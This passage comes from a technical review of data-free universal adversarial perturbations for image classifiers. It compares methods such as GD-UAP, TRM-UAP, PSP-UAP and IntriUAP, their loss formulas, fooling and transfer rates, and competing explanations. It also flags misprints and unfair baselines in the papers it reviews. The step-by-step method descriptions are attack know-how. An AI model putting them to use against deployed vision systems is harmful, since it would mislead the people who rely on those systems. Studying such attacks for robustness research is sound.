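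These rates apply to one image size. Zhang's pattern for VGG-16 fooled 89.5% of images at 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the search, but only 54.1% at 168 and 62.9% at 336. Randomly resizing the pattern during the search raised the rates at 168 and 336 to 64.3% and 71.5%, but lowered the rate at 224 by about three percentage points.

Later work also uses jigsaws and noise outside classification. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal pattern that protects pictures against unwanted editing by diffusion models, a type of AI image generator. The pattern makes the editing model treat any picture as if it showed different content, chosen in advance. The method can find this pattern using jigsaws or Gaussian noise plus a single image of the chosen content, although real pictures make the effect stronger and more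 consistent.

### A ratio of activations, and fewer layers

By 2021 the stand-in images had improved, but activation-based methods still treated all the chosen layers alike and ignored negative activations. Liu changed both in TRM-UAP ("truncated ratio maximization").

TRM-UAP uses the values from each convolution layer before ReLU, when they can still be negative. It splits them into positive values, C₊, and negative values, C₋, and optimizes the pattern to increase the ratio ‖C₊‖₂ / ‖C₋‖₂. If a layer has the values 3, 1, −0.1 and −4, the positive norm is 3.16, the negative norm is 4.00 and the ratio is 0.79. GD-UAP could increase only the 3 and the 1, because ReLU turns the other two into zeros. TRM-UAP can also raise the ratio by increasing the −0.1 and the −4. Once the −0.1 rises above zero, it counts as a positive value, and increasing it further still raises the ratio. In Liu's tests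 with patterns from ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, including the negative values raised fooling rates by about 8 to 18 points.

The second change is to drop the deeper layers. Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which appear in almost any picture, while deep layers respond to features of particular categories. Liu expected a pattern that disturbs the early layers to work on more images and more networks. The full objective is to maximize

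Σ log ‖C₊⁽ⁱ⁾(x + δ)‖₂ − α Σ log ‖C₋⁽ⁱ⁾(x + δ)‖₂,

where i is the layer, x is a stand-in image and α sets the importance of the negative values. The first sum runs over layers 1 to l′ and the second over layers 1 to l″, so the two can stop at different depths. On ResNet-152, Liu keeps the first 30% of the layers for the positive values and the first 20% for the negative ones. On VGG-16 the shares are 80% and 70%.

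GD-UAP is a special case of this formula. If the first sum runs over all layers and the second over none, the formula reduces to the sum of log ‖C₊⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂. Since C₊ is a layer's output after ReLU, this is GD-UAP's loss with the sign reversed, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing that loss. Setting x to zero gives the version that uses the pattern alone, and setting it to Gaussian noise gives the range prior. The match is exact for simple networks such as VGG-16. The two differ slightly on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, where the original GD-UAP uses the outputs of whole blocks instead of single convolution layers.

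TRM-UAP uses Gaussian noise and jigsaws with smoothed edges between the blocks as stand-in images. It presents them in order of increasing difficulty, an approach known as curriculum learning. The spread of the noise and the number of jigsaw blocks both start small and increase as the search goes on. Liu found that the search has trouble settling on a good pattern if it starts with complex images.

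### Crops of the unfinished pattern

Lee and colleagues took their stand-in images from a source that every search already has, the pattern itself. When they gave an unfinished pattern to the classifier DenseNet-121, its label for the whole was "safe", but its labels for smaller regions included "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". A pattern that disturbs a network's features evidently contains shapes to which those features respond. Their method, PSP-UAP, repeats these steps up to 10,000 times:

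1. Add random noise to the current pattern.
2. Cut ten random regions from the result and enlarge each to full size. These are the stand-in images.
3. Choose one of three transformations: a rotation of up to 6 degrees, a rescaling by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cutting the image into four blocks and shuffling them.
4. For each stand-in, compare the network's output with and without the pattern, and give more weight to those on which the pattern has had little effect.
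5. Change the pattern so as to raise the activations for the transformed images, with the pattern added.

Researchers had long used transformations like those in step 3 to make attacks on single images carry over to other networks. But in tests with ResNet-152, Lee and colleagues found that when plain noise stood in for training images, transforming it lowered the fooling rates of both GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. The rates rose when both methods used crops of the pattern instead and transformed the crops.

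For step 4, the method measures the difference between two sets of category probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight is one divided by this number. A stand-in with a divergence of 2 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a divergence of 0.1 gets a weight of 10. The printed loss, however, puts the weight wₙ inside the logarithm:

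Loss = −Σₙ Σᵢ log ( wₙ ‖Aᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂ ),

where xₙ is a stand-in, T the transformation and Aᵢ the activation at layer i. Since log(wₙ‖Aᵢ‖) equals log wₙ + log ‖Aᵢ‖, a fixed weight in this position only adds a constant and does not affect the gradient. To favour the difficult images, it has to multiply the logarithm. The published tests do show an effect of weighting, so the program probably differs from the formula.

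PSP-UAP drops Liu's negative term and goes back to using activations after ReLU, as GD-UAP does. It keeps the easy-to-hard schedule and also leaves out deep layers on some networks.

### White-box rates compared

The table shows white-box fooling rates in percent on the ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation limit of 10. Most of the rates come from Lee and colleagues, but the 2018 rates for GD-UAP come from the original paper. The older AlexNet figures are for CaffeNet, a nearly identical network. The last row shows SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that uses real training images.

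| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool (2017) | 80.92 | 47.10 | 43.62 | – | 56.44 | – |
| GD-UAP with noise (2018) | 87.02 | 63.08 | 64.67 | 37.30 | 71.44 | 64.70 |
| GD-UAP, re-run by Liu (2023) | 85.24 | 90.01 | 87.34 | 45.96 | 45.87 | 70.88 |
| Class impressions (2018) | 89.04 | 71.59 | 72.84 | 60.72 | 75.28 | 73.89 |
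| PD-UA (2019) | – | 70.69 | 64.98 | 46.39 | 67.12 | – |
| Cosine-UAP (2021) | 91.07 | 89.48 | 86.81 | 65.35 | 87.57 | 84.06 |
| AT-UAP-U (2022) | 96.66 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 | 82.60 | 87.95 |
| TRM-UAP (2023) | 93.53 | 94.30 | 91.35 | 67.46 | 85.32 | 86.39 |
| PSP-UAP (2025) | 91.77 | 96.26 | 94.65 | 85.65 | 81.43 | 89.95 |
| SGA-UAP, with real images | 97.43 | 98.36 | 97.69 | 94.04 | 92.12 | 95.93 |

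Between 2018 and 2025 the best data-free average rose from 73.89% to 89.95%, which is within 6 points of SGA-UAP. PSP-UAP leads TRM-UAP by 3.6 points on average, but only because it is 18 points ahead on ResNet-152. On the other four networks, both methods average about 91%. Lee and colleagues suggest that rates are weaker on some networks because the transformations disturb the early layers, which their loss includes. This can weaken the attack on the source network even as it improves transfer. AT-UAP-U had reached a higher average than TRM-UAP a year earlier, but Liu's comparison does not include it.

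Lee and colleagues also ran PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP on newer architectures. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, the white-box rates were 86.57% for PSP-UAP and 40.71% for TRM-UAP. On DeiT3, a vision transformer, they were only 9.54% and 6.73%, about what random noise achieves on the older classifiers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others, instead of sliding filters across the image. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure on DeiT3 to the methods' design, which was intended for convolutional networks. So far, the claim that one recipe works on many kinds of network holds only for convolutional networks.

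### Why GD-UAP has two sets of rates

The two GD-UAP rows differ by 27 points on VGG-16 and by 26 points in the opposite direction on GoogLeNet. The second row is from Liu's re-run of GD-UAP under the same conditions as TRM-UAP.

Two other sets of experiments suggest that those conditions, not GD-UAP's activation objective, are the cause. With Gaussian noise and the cosine loss, Zhang's fooling rate was 76.1% on VGG-16 and 48.7% on GoogLeNet. With a plain grey image and a label-changing loss, Li and colleagues had rates of 51.1% and 35.8%. Neither group used the activation objective, yet VGG-16 was easier to fool than GoogLeNet in both cases. The same was true in Liu's re-run, but not in the 2018 results. A plausible explanation is that the later groups used different trained copies of the networks from those used in 2018, since copies of the same architecture can have quite different weights.

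TRM-UAP's apparent improvement over GD-UAP depends on which GD-UAP results are used as the baseline. The improvement is 31 points on VGG-16 and 14 on GoogLeNet over the 2018 figures, but 4 and 39 points over Liu's re-run. The re-run is the fairer baseline because the conditions match.

Other entries in these tables also need care. In the PD-UA row, the GoogLeNet rate comes from a version of the method that searches without noise, and the other three rates come from a version that searches with it. Liu, Ji and colleagues also re-ran GD-UAP with noise and found 52.67% on VGG-19, 12 points below the original rate. Their average for the re-run, 64.65%, is wrong. It was probably copied from Li and colleagues, who had printed it a year earlier next to the 2018 rates, for which it is nearly correct. For class impressions on VGG-19, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu print both 72.84% and 69.45%. The lower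 number is probably a copying error, because it is also their transfer rate from VGG-19 to VGG-16.

### Settings chosen with ImageNet images

"Data-free" refers only to how these methods compute a pattern, not to how researchers choose the settings. Lee and colleagues set the transformations and the number of crops in PSP-UAP by measuring fooling rates on 1,000 images from the ImageNet training set. They also chose the share of layers for each network as Liu did, by trying different shares and keeping the one with the highest fooling rate. An attacker without any photographs could not tune the settings this way.

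The chosen shares do not follow a simple rule:

| Network | TRM-UAP, positive values | TRM-UAP, negative values | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 20% | 65% |

Both methods drop more layers on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 than on the VGG networks, which fits Liu's argument that deep layers are too specific. But the best share of layers to keep for ResNet-152 more than doubles between the two methods. Among the newer networks, Lee and colleagues keep 90% of the layers in DenseNet-121 and 20% in Inception-v3, although both are deep. The right share appears to depend on the architecture and the rest of the method, so an attacker could not work it out from the network's depth.

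Some of the other settings have little effect on the fooling rate. PSP-UAP has a "temperature", which controls how sharply the network's probabilities favour the top category when the method computes its weights. Lee and colleagues tuned it for each network, but using one value for all five lowers the average white-box fooling rate only from 89.95% to 89.5%. The rate also stays fairly stable across different rotations and numbers of crops.

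Tuning can also affect the baseline in a comparison. Lee and colleagues had to find their own TRM-UAP settings for four networks that Liu had not tested. TRM-UAP fooled one of these, MobileNet-v3, on 79.7% of images with a perturbation limit of 8 but only 73.1% with a limit of 10. Any pattern allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one, so the search at 10 missed a better pattern. PSP-UAP's 17-point lead on that network, 90.4% against 73.1%, is therefore partly due to a weak run of TRM-UAP.

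## Why large activations change the output

In its strictest form, GD-UAP only raises the network's response to the pattern itself. A photograph is a much stronger signal than the pattern, so it is not obvious why adding the pattern should change the photograph's label.

Mopuri and Garg attributed the effect to errors that build up from layer to layer, and Lee and colleagues still gave much the same explanation in 2025. Other researchers have proposed that the pattern's features outweigh the photograph's, or that a network's layers strongly amplify a few directions of change. These explanations are compatible but make different predictions.

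### The change grows from layer to layer

Mopuri and colleagues compared the activations of VGG-16 with and without the pattern. For a photograph x, the relative change at layer i is

‖lᵢ(x + δ) − lᵢ(x)‖₂ / ‖lᵢ(x)‖₂.

A value of 1 means the change is as large as the original activations. The relative change rose steadily with depth and was larger for patterns made with training images.

The perturbation's relative size can grow modestly at each layer and still become large. A pattern with every value at the limit of 10 is roughly 8% as strong as a uniform mid-grey image. At the input to the last layer of VGG-16, the pattern made without any images caused a relative change of 86.7%. Growing from 8% to 86.7% over the 15 preceding layers requires an average increase of only about 17% per layer.

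Mopuri and colleagues then compared the change at the input to the last layer, measured on 1,000 photographs, with the fooling rate on all 50,000:

| Pattern | Relative change | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, pattern alone | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP with noise as a stand-in | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP with training images | 3.169 | 77.77% |

The fooling rate rises with the relative change, as the accumulation account predicts, but this is a correlation across four patterns on one network. The value for random noise, 0.06%, also looks too small. A change of that size could alter a label only if the two highest scores were almost tied, which is unlikely for as many as one photograph in twelve. The value may be a misprint or use a different scale.

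The effect on the output also depends on the direction of the change, not only its size. Suppose the last layer receives two activations, 3 and 4. If the pattern turns them into 6 and 8, the relative change is 1, but every category's score doubles (ignoring constant terms) and the label stays the same. Turning them into 7 and 1 is also a relative change of 1, but it reverses which feature is larger, so the label may well change.

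### Does the response to the pattern alone carry over?

The search could work on photographs if the network simply added the two responses together:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f(δ),

where f is the output of the last convolution layer. Raising the response to the pattern alone would then change the output for every photograph by the same amount. Mopuri and colleagues call this explanation local linearity. They tested it on VGG-16 by recording ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ and ‖f(δ)‖₂ during a search that used only the pattern. The two quantities were not approximately equal, so they rejected the explanation.

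The network's response to a pattern alone was strongly correlated, however, with how much the pattern changed a photograph's activations, and Mopuri and colleagues conclude that their method relies on this correlation. The search works if patterns that produce a larger response on their own also tend to change a photograph's activations more, even if the two amounts differ.

The correlation between activation size and fooling rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measurements come from successive stages of a search. Both grow as the perturbation improves, and any two quantities that grow over the same period will be correlated. A stricter test would compare many unrelated perturbations of equal strength. The correlation also doesn't explain why activation size and fooling rate should be related.

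A network can fail the test of Mopuri and colleagues and still be close to linear for small changes around each photograph, which is the usual mathematical meaning of local linearity. For example, if a photograph makes a unit active and the pattern slightly lowers its activation, the unit responds linearly to that change, but ReLU makes its response to the pattern alone zero.

### One label for most images

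Many universal patterns make a network give most photographs the same label, even though an untargeted attack only has to change each photograph's label, no matter to what. Zhang examined a pattern for VGG-16 that changed 97.4% of labels. With the pattern added, the network labelled 90.1% of all validation images "brain coral", although the search for the pattern made no reference to that category.

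Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed such dominant labels in 2016 and suggested that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If that were the only reason, and the share of photographs given a label reflected the size of its region, "brain coral" would have to occupy more space than the other 999 categories combined. Strong random noise should then often produce this label too. But when Zhang used noise that changed 42.7% of labels, only 50 of the 50,000 images received the label "brain coral". That is 0.1%, the share expected if all 1,000 categories were equally likely.

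The dominant label also depends on the photographs used in the search. When Zhang used training images from a single category, the fooling rate fell only slightly and repeated runs usually produced the same dominant label. A different category produced a different dominant label, although the network and its regions had not changed.

Zhang's explanation is that the pattern contributes more to the network's response than the photograph does. The categories that scored highest for the pattern alone were almost exactly those that scored highest on average for photographs with the pattern added. Zhang also recorded each layer's response to the photograph, to the pattern and to the two together, and used cosine similarity to compare the joint response with each of the others. The joint response was more similar to the response to the photograph in the first few layers, but to the response to the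 pattern in most later layers, especially near the output.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2020 in *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images*, using correlations between the final scores. According to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, universal patterns dominated the images in these tests, while perturbations made for a single image did not. The survey describes the images as behaving like noise added to the universal pattern, whereas the perturbation is usually seen as noise added to the image.

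The pattern's influence on the final scores also grew along with the fooling rate during Zhang's search. This is again only a correlation over time, but Zhang also tested a different goal. Cosine-UAP normally pushes the scores for the attacked photograph away from those for the clean one. The alternative version pulled the attacked photograph's scores towards those for the pattern alone, which directly rewards the pattern's dominance over the photograph. Both versions used training images.

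| Goal | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move away from the clean photograph | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Move towards the pattern | 95.7% | 90.7% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 80.2% |

Rewarding dominance was enough to fool all five networks, but on four of them it worked less well than the normal goal. Combining the two goals also worked less well than the normal goal alone. Dominance therefore seems to be one effective way to change labels, and the search can find it even when dominance isn't rewarded.

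These experiments mostly used patterns made with real images and a loss on the final scores. GD-UAP patterns behaved in broadly the same way but had less influence in the last few layers. Zhang suggests this is because GD-UAP raises activations at all layers instead of concentrating on the output.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, connect a similar effect to neural collapse, in which a network's features for images of the same category become nearly identical late in training. Their method attacks the layer where this happens, and the resulting pattern makes the features of all photographs cluster around its own. They found that the collapse became stronger under attack. This fits Zhang's account, since photographs whose features cluster around the pattern's should also receive its label.

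### Why a faint pattern can outweigh a photograph

It is surprising that a pattern people can hardly see can dominate a network's response. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, attribute this to networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency content, which is detail that changes over a few pixels, such as thin stripes. Smooth shading, by contrast, is low-frequency. A faint pattern of fine detail can therefore produce a strong response. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) also uses frequency, describing the directions to which networks are sensitive on any image in terms of Fourier basis functions, which are regular waves of light and dark.

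If frequency matters, photographs with a lot of fine detail should be harder to overwhelm. Zhang found some support for this among the photographs whose labels did not change. Five patterns from separate runs on VGG-16 each left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 labels unchanged, largely on the same photographs. Two of the patterns failed on 1,282 and 1,307 photographs, and 1,028 photographs were in both sets, compared with about 34 if the failures had been random. The overlap was also high between patterns made on different networks.

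Some photographs therefore resist universal patterns in general. A few resist simply because they already have the dominant label, brain coral, but ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs with that label, too few to explain the rest. In a preliminary check, the resistant photographs tended to have more edges, contrast and repeated detail. Zhang did not test whether adding or removing these features changes a photograph's resistance, so this link is also correlational.

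### Directions that the layers amplify

A different explanation starts from the network's weights. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, treat each layer as nearly linear around a photograph:

fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x)δ.

Here fᵢ is the output of layer i, and its Jacobian matrix Jᵢ(x) contains the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, for example by multiplying one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1. The direction of greatest stretch is the leading singular vector, and the amount of stretch is its singular value. A matrix is ill-conditioned if its largest stretch is much greater than its smallest.

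Khrulkov and Oseledets look for one δ that the Jacobians of many photographs all stretch strongly:

maximize Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q, with the largest value in δ fixed at 10.

A larger q gives more weight to the units that change most, and they mainly used q = 10. Their algorithm repeatedly multiplies the pattern by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, which carries the changes at the layer back to the pixels. Because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, each round keeps only the sign of the result, so practically every value in the final pattern is 10 or −10. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extended the method to patterns that change only some of the pixels.

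The method is not data-free, but it needs few photographs. With 16, it fooled VGG-19 on 56% of validation images, and with 64, on 60%. This suggests that the Jacobians of different photographs stretch many of the same directions most, which would help explain why a single perturbation works on so many images.

If stretch were all that mattered, the layers with the largest singular values should give the strongest patterns. They do not:

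| Layer used | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

On both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gave the best pattern. One likely reason is that a singular value measures the absolute change in activations, and activations differ in size between layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets did find that singular values roughly matched fooling rates across networks. ResNet-50 had much smaller singular values than the VGG networks and a lower best fooling rate, 44%. They also describe VGG-19's singular values as generally larger than VGG-16's, but they are smaller at all four layers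 in the table, even though VGG-19 is easier to fool.

Their patterns do not seem to depend on a dominant label. In their examples, VGG-19 classified mashed potato as a flatworm, a flagpole as a letter opener and a coffee mug as a candle, mostly with low confidence. These few examples don't establish how common this is, but a pattern can evidently disrupt a photograph's features without imposing a single label.

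### From linear layers to a data-free attack

The dilate loss, which Sam and colleagues proposed in 2019, maximizes the L2 norm of a layer's activations before ReLU. At the first layer, these activations are Wx + b, where x is the input, W contains the weights and b is a constant. Adding a pattern δ to a photograph changes them by exactly Wδ, whatever the photograph shows. If b is ignored, maximizing the response to the pattern alone, which requires no photographs, is the same as maximizing the change it causes in any photograph's activations. This is no longer exact at deeper layers, because the photograph affects which units ReLU sets to zero.

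The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports a white-box rate of 52.0% on VGG-19 for the dilate loss, which measures activations before ReLU. GD-UAP's original rates on the same network were 40.68% with the pattern alone and 64.67% with noise, so measuring activations before ReLU does not by itself make up for a poor stand-in image.

Yan and Tian use the weights more directly in IntriUAP, their data-free method from 2025. They start from the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region, have a constant of 1 and cannot magnify a change. Convolution, fully connected layers and batch normalization (a rescaling step) are linear in a trained network. For a simple chain of such layers,

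Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_ℓ‖,

where ‖W_k‖ is the largest singular value of layer k. Any magnification must therefore come from the linear layers.

This is only an upper limit. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10. The limit is 100, but every change grows by a factor of just 10, because the direction that one layer stretches is not the one that the other stretches. To get close to the limit, the change has to line up with the preferred direction of each layer in turn, and IntriUAP searches for a pattern that does this:

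1. For each linear layer, compute the direction v_k that it stretches most.
2. Pass the pattern through the network and record δ_k, the change that arrives at each layer.
3. Adjust the pattern to increase Σ |⟨δ_k, v_k⟩|, which grows when δ_k is large and points along v_k.
4. Clip the pattern to the perturbation limit and repeat.

In the printed algorithm, the change leaving a layer is W_k(x_k + δ_k) − W_kx_k. This equals W_kδ_k, so the stand-in image x cancels out and should not affect the result. In the experiments, however, it did affect the fooling rate, which on VGG-16 was 93.40% with the range prior and 80.40% with uniform noise. The program therefore probably also includes the nonlinear layers in the calculation.

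With the range prior, IntriUAP fooled AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 92 to 94% of images, ResNet-152 on 65.47% and GoogLeNet on 60.42%. The GoogLeNet rate is between the 71.44% originally reported for GD-UAP and the 45.87% from Liu's re-run. These results show that the weights of the linear layers contain enough information for a strong attack, but not that singular vectors explain why other patterns work, since TRM-UAP does about as well on the same VGG networks without computing them.

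Because the loss needs no final scores, IntriUAP can also run on only the first part of a network. Yan and Tian report that the fooling rate falls by only 4% when the attacker can see half of the linear layers, but this is true of just two of the four networks they tested:

| Share of layers visible | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.35% | 40.65% | 57.95% | 73.51% |
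| 50% | 90.01% | 56.20% | 67.10% | 78.62% |
| 75% | 92.77% | 59.81% | 91.49% | 91.31% |
| 100% | 94.03% | 60.43% | 93.40% | 92.28% |

With half the layers visible, the loss is about 4 points on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, 14 on VGG-19 and 26 on VGG-16. Using only the early layers still produces a pattern far stronger than noise on all four networks, as expected from the linear account. On the VGG networks, however, including the third quarter of the layers makes the pattern much stronger.

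### Tests that change the network

Most of this evidence comes from watching a network under attack. A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the fooling rate changes too.

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measured how strongly a few units dominate a layer. They converted the layer's activations into shares that add up to one and computed their entropy, which is high when many units contribute and low when a few dominate. For example, four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. In the shallow layers, entropy was similar with and without a universal perturbation. In the deep layers, it was much lower with the perturbation, and close to the entropy when the perturbation was the only input.

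They then altered ordinary photographs to lower this entropy and trained the network to label them correctly, without using any universal patterns. Across seven networks, the average share of images that attacks could shift to a chosen label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. This is better evidence than the correlations that dominance matters. But training on altered photographs can make a network more robust for other reasons, and the attacks were targeted and used real images.

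Mopuri and colleagues tested a hybrid network whose first stage is a scattering transform, a fixed calculation that cannot magnify a change in its input. GD-UAP patterns from VGG-13 and ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid on 31% of images on average, compared with 44% when each network's patterns attacked the other network. The lower rate fits the amplification account. But Mopuri and colleagues did not compute a pattern on the hybrid itself, so it may also have been harder to fool because it resembles the source networks less. The hybrid's later layers are ordinary convolution layers, which can still amplify the changes that reach them.

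## Transfer between architectures

An attacker who lacks the target network's weights has to compute the perturbation on a different network, the source, and rely on it transferring to the target. Only transfer rates, not white-box rates, show whether it does. In this section, the source and target networks both classify ImageNet photographs but usually have different architectures.

### How to read a source-by-target table

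Researchers usually report transfer in a square table, with a row for each source network and a column for each target. Mopuri and colleagues published this one in 2018 for GD-UAP with noise as the stand-in image. Each entry is the percentage fooling rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Source | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
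| CaffeNet | **87.0** | 66.0 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| VGG-F | 59.9 | **91.9** | 52.2 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 40.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 44.7 | 46.1 | **71.4** | 38.0 | 37.9 | 34.6 |
| VGG-16 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 46.6 | **63.1** | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49.1 | 53.5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | **64.7** | 35.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 27.8 | 26.5 | **37.3** |

Each row gives the results for one pattern. The pattern from CaffeNet, for example, fools CaffeNet on 87% of images, VGG-F on 66% and ResNet-152 on 39%. The bold diagonal entries are white-box rates, and the rest are transfer rates. The average of a row without its diagonal entry shows how well that source's pattern transfers, and the same average for a column shows how easily other networks' patterns fool that target.

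Even the lowest rate in the table, 26.5% from ResNet-152 to VGG-19, is about three times the rate for random noise.

Published averages often include the white-box rate, which is measured on the same network used to make the perturbation, and this can change the ranking of methods. For perturbations made with GoogLeNet, Lee and colleagues report an average fooling rate of 72.78% for TRM-UAP and 72.39% for PSP-UAP. Without the white-box rates, PSP-UAP ranks higher, with 70.1% against 69.6% for TRM-UAP.

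Authors can also mix up rows and columns. Liu describes the rows of the TRM-UAP table as targets, while Lee and colleagues print the same numbers with the rows as sources. Lee and colleagues' version is almost certainly right. When they ran TRM-UAP on four other networks, the patterns fooled AlexNet on 45 to 59% of images, which is closer to the transfer rates in AlexNet's column of Liu's table (46 to 60%) than to those in its row (27 to 60%).

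### The first transfer rates

Mopuri and Garg published the first table of transfer rates between networks for a data-free method in 2017. Across five networks, Fast Feature Fool averaged a white-box fooling rate of 61.9% and a transfer rate of 41.31%. In 2018, GD-UAP averaged 69.24% and 45.13%. Its table added ResNet-152, which lowered the transfer average because it was both the worst source and the hardest target. On the five networks in both tables, the average transfer rate rose from 41.3% to 50.2%. Some of this gain probably comes from GD-UAP's use of noise, which Fast Feature Fool did not use.

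GoogLeNet was an exception, because its average transfer rate to the other four networks fell from 44.4% to 41.7% even though its white-box rate rose from 56.44% to 71.44%.

The five patterns from other networks fooled ResNet-152 on 35 to 41% of images. Their average was 37.3%, the same rate as ResNet-152's own pattern. Having the target's weights therefore gave the attacker no advantage, and the patterns from CaffeNet and VGG-F even did better than ResNet-152's own.

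GD-UAP itself reached 66.68% on ResNet-152 with training images, and the later PSP-UAP reaches 85.65% without them. The earlier figure of about 37% is therefore not the most that any pattern can achieve on this network, and it was low because the 2018 search was bad at finding the network's weaknesses. With PSP-UAP, ResNet-152's own pattern beats the average of the other networks' patterns by 24 points.

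### Transfer by 2025

Lee and colleagues ran PSP-UAP, which uses crops of the unfinished pattern as stand-in images, five times on each of five networks. These are the average fooling rates in percent:

| Source | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | **91.77** | 76.56 | 74.07 | 49.20 | 66.00 |
| VGG-16 | 50.40 | **96.26** | 92.60 | 74.10 | 64.89 |
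| VGG-19 | 48.93 | 94.55 | **94.65** | 67.13 | 58.83 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.82 | 88.59 | 87.35 | **85.65** | 76.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 65.22 | 78.43 | 79.26 | 57.63 | **81.43** |

The 20 transfer rates average 70.4%, compared with 60.0% for TRM-UAP and 59.3% for AT-UAP-U on the same networks. The three methods' white-box averages are within four points of each other, so the methods differ much more in transfer than in white-box strength.

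The best source network depends on the method. The next table gives each source's average transfer rate to the other four networks for each method, including IntriUAP, in which Yan and Tian align the perturbation with the direction each layer amplifies most.

| Source | AT-UAP-U | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | IntriUAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.3% | 44.3% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 56.6% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 49.5% |
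| VGG-19 | 63.7% | 57.4% | 67.4% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 55.4% | 65.4% | 77.7% | 46.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.6% | 69.6% | 70.1% | 40.8% |

ResNet-152 is the best source for PSP-UAP but the worst for AT-UAP-U, and GoogLeNet is the best for TRM-UAP but the worst for IntriUAP. An attacker therefore cannot pick a source by its architecture alone. The averages also overstate how well perturbations transfer from the two VGG networks, because each has a very similar network among its targets. Without VGG-19 as a target, VGG-16's average for PSP-UAP drops from 70.5% to 63.1%.

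Apart from VGG-16 and VGG-19, networks with similar architectures are not always the best sources for attacking each other. Lee and colleagues also computed a PSP-UAP pattern on ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-152. It fooled ResNet-152 on 60.90% of images, while the patterns from VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled it on 74.10% and 67.13%. For the patterns that Ye and colleagues computed using images, however, ResNet-50 was the best source for ResNet-152, at 65.16%, with VGG-19 next at 49.34%.

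Some patterns fool another network more often than the one they were made on. The PSP-UAP pattern made on ResNet-152 fools both VGG networks more often than it fools ResNet-152. The pattern made on Inception-v3 fools Inception-v3 on 65.38% of images and VGG-16 on 78.38%.

### Why transfer is lopsided

The pattern from AlexNet fools VGG-16 on 76.56% of images, but VGG-16's pattern fools AlexNet on only 50.40%, mainly because VGG-16 is an easier target. Other networks' PSP-UAP patterns fool VGG-16 on 84.5% of images on average, compared with 55.8% for AlexNet. AlexNet's own pattern fools it on over 90% of images, but it is the hardest of the five networks to fool with another network's pattern. One possible reason is that its first filters, which cover 11 by 11 pixels compared with 3 by 3 in the VGG networks, average out much of the fine detail in other networks' patterns.

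In other pairs, the source matters more. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are about equally hard targets, with average transfer rates of 62.0% and 66.4%, but the rate is 76.00% from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet and only 57.63% in the opposite direction. ResNet-152 is also the better source overall, with an average transfer rate of 77.7%, compared with 70.1% for GoogLeNet.

### How much the rates vary

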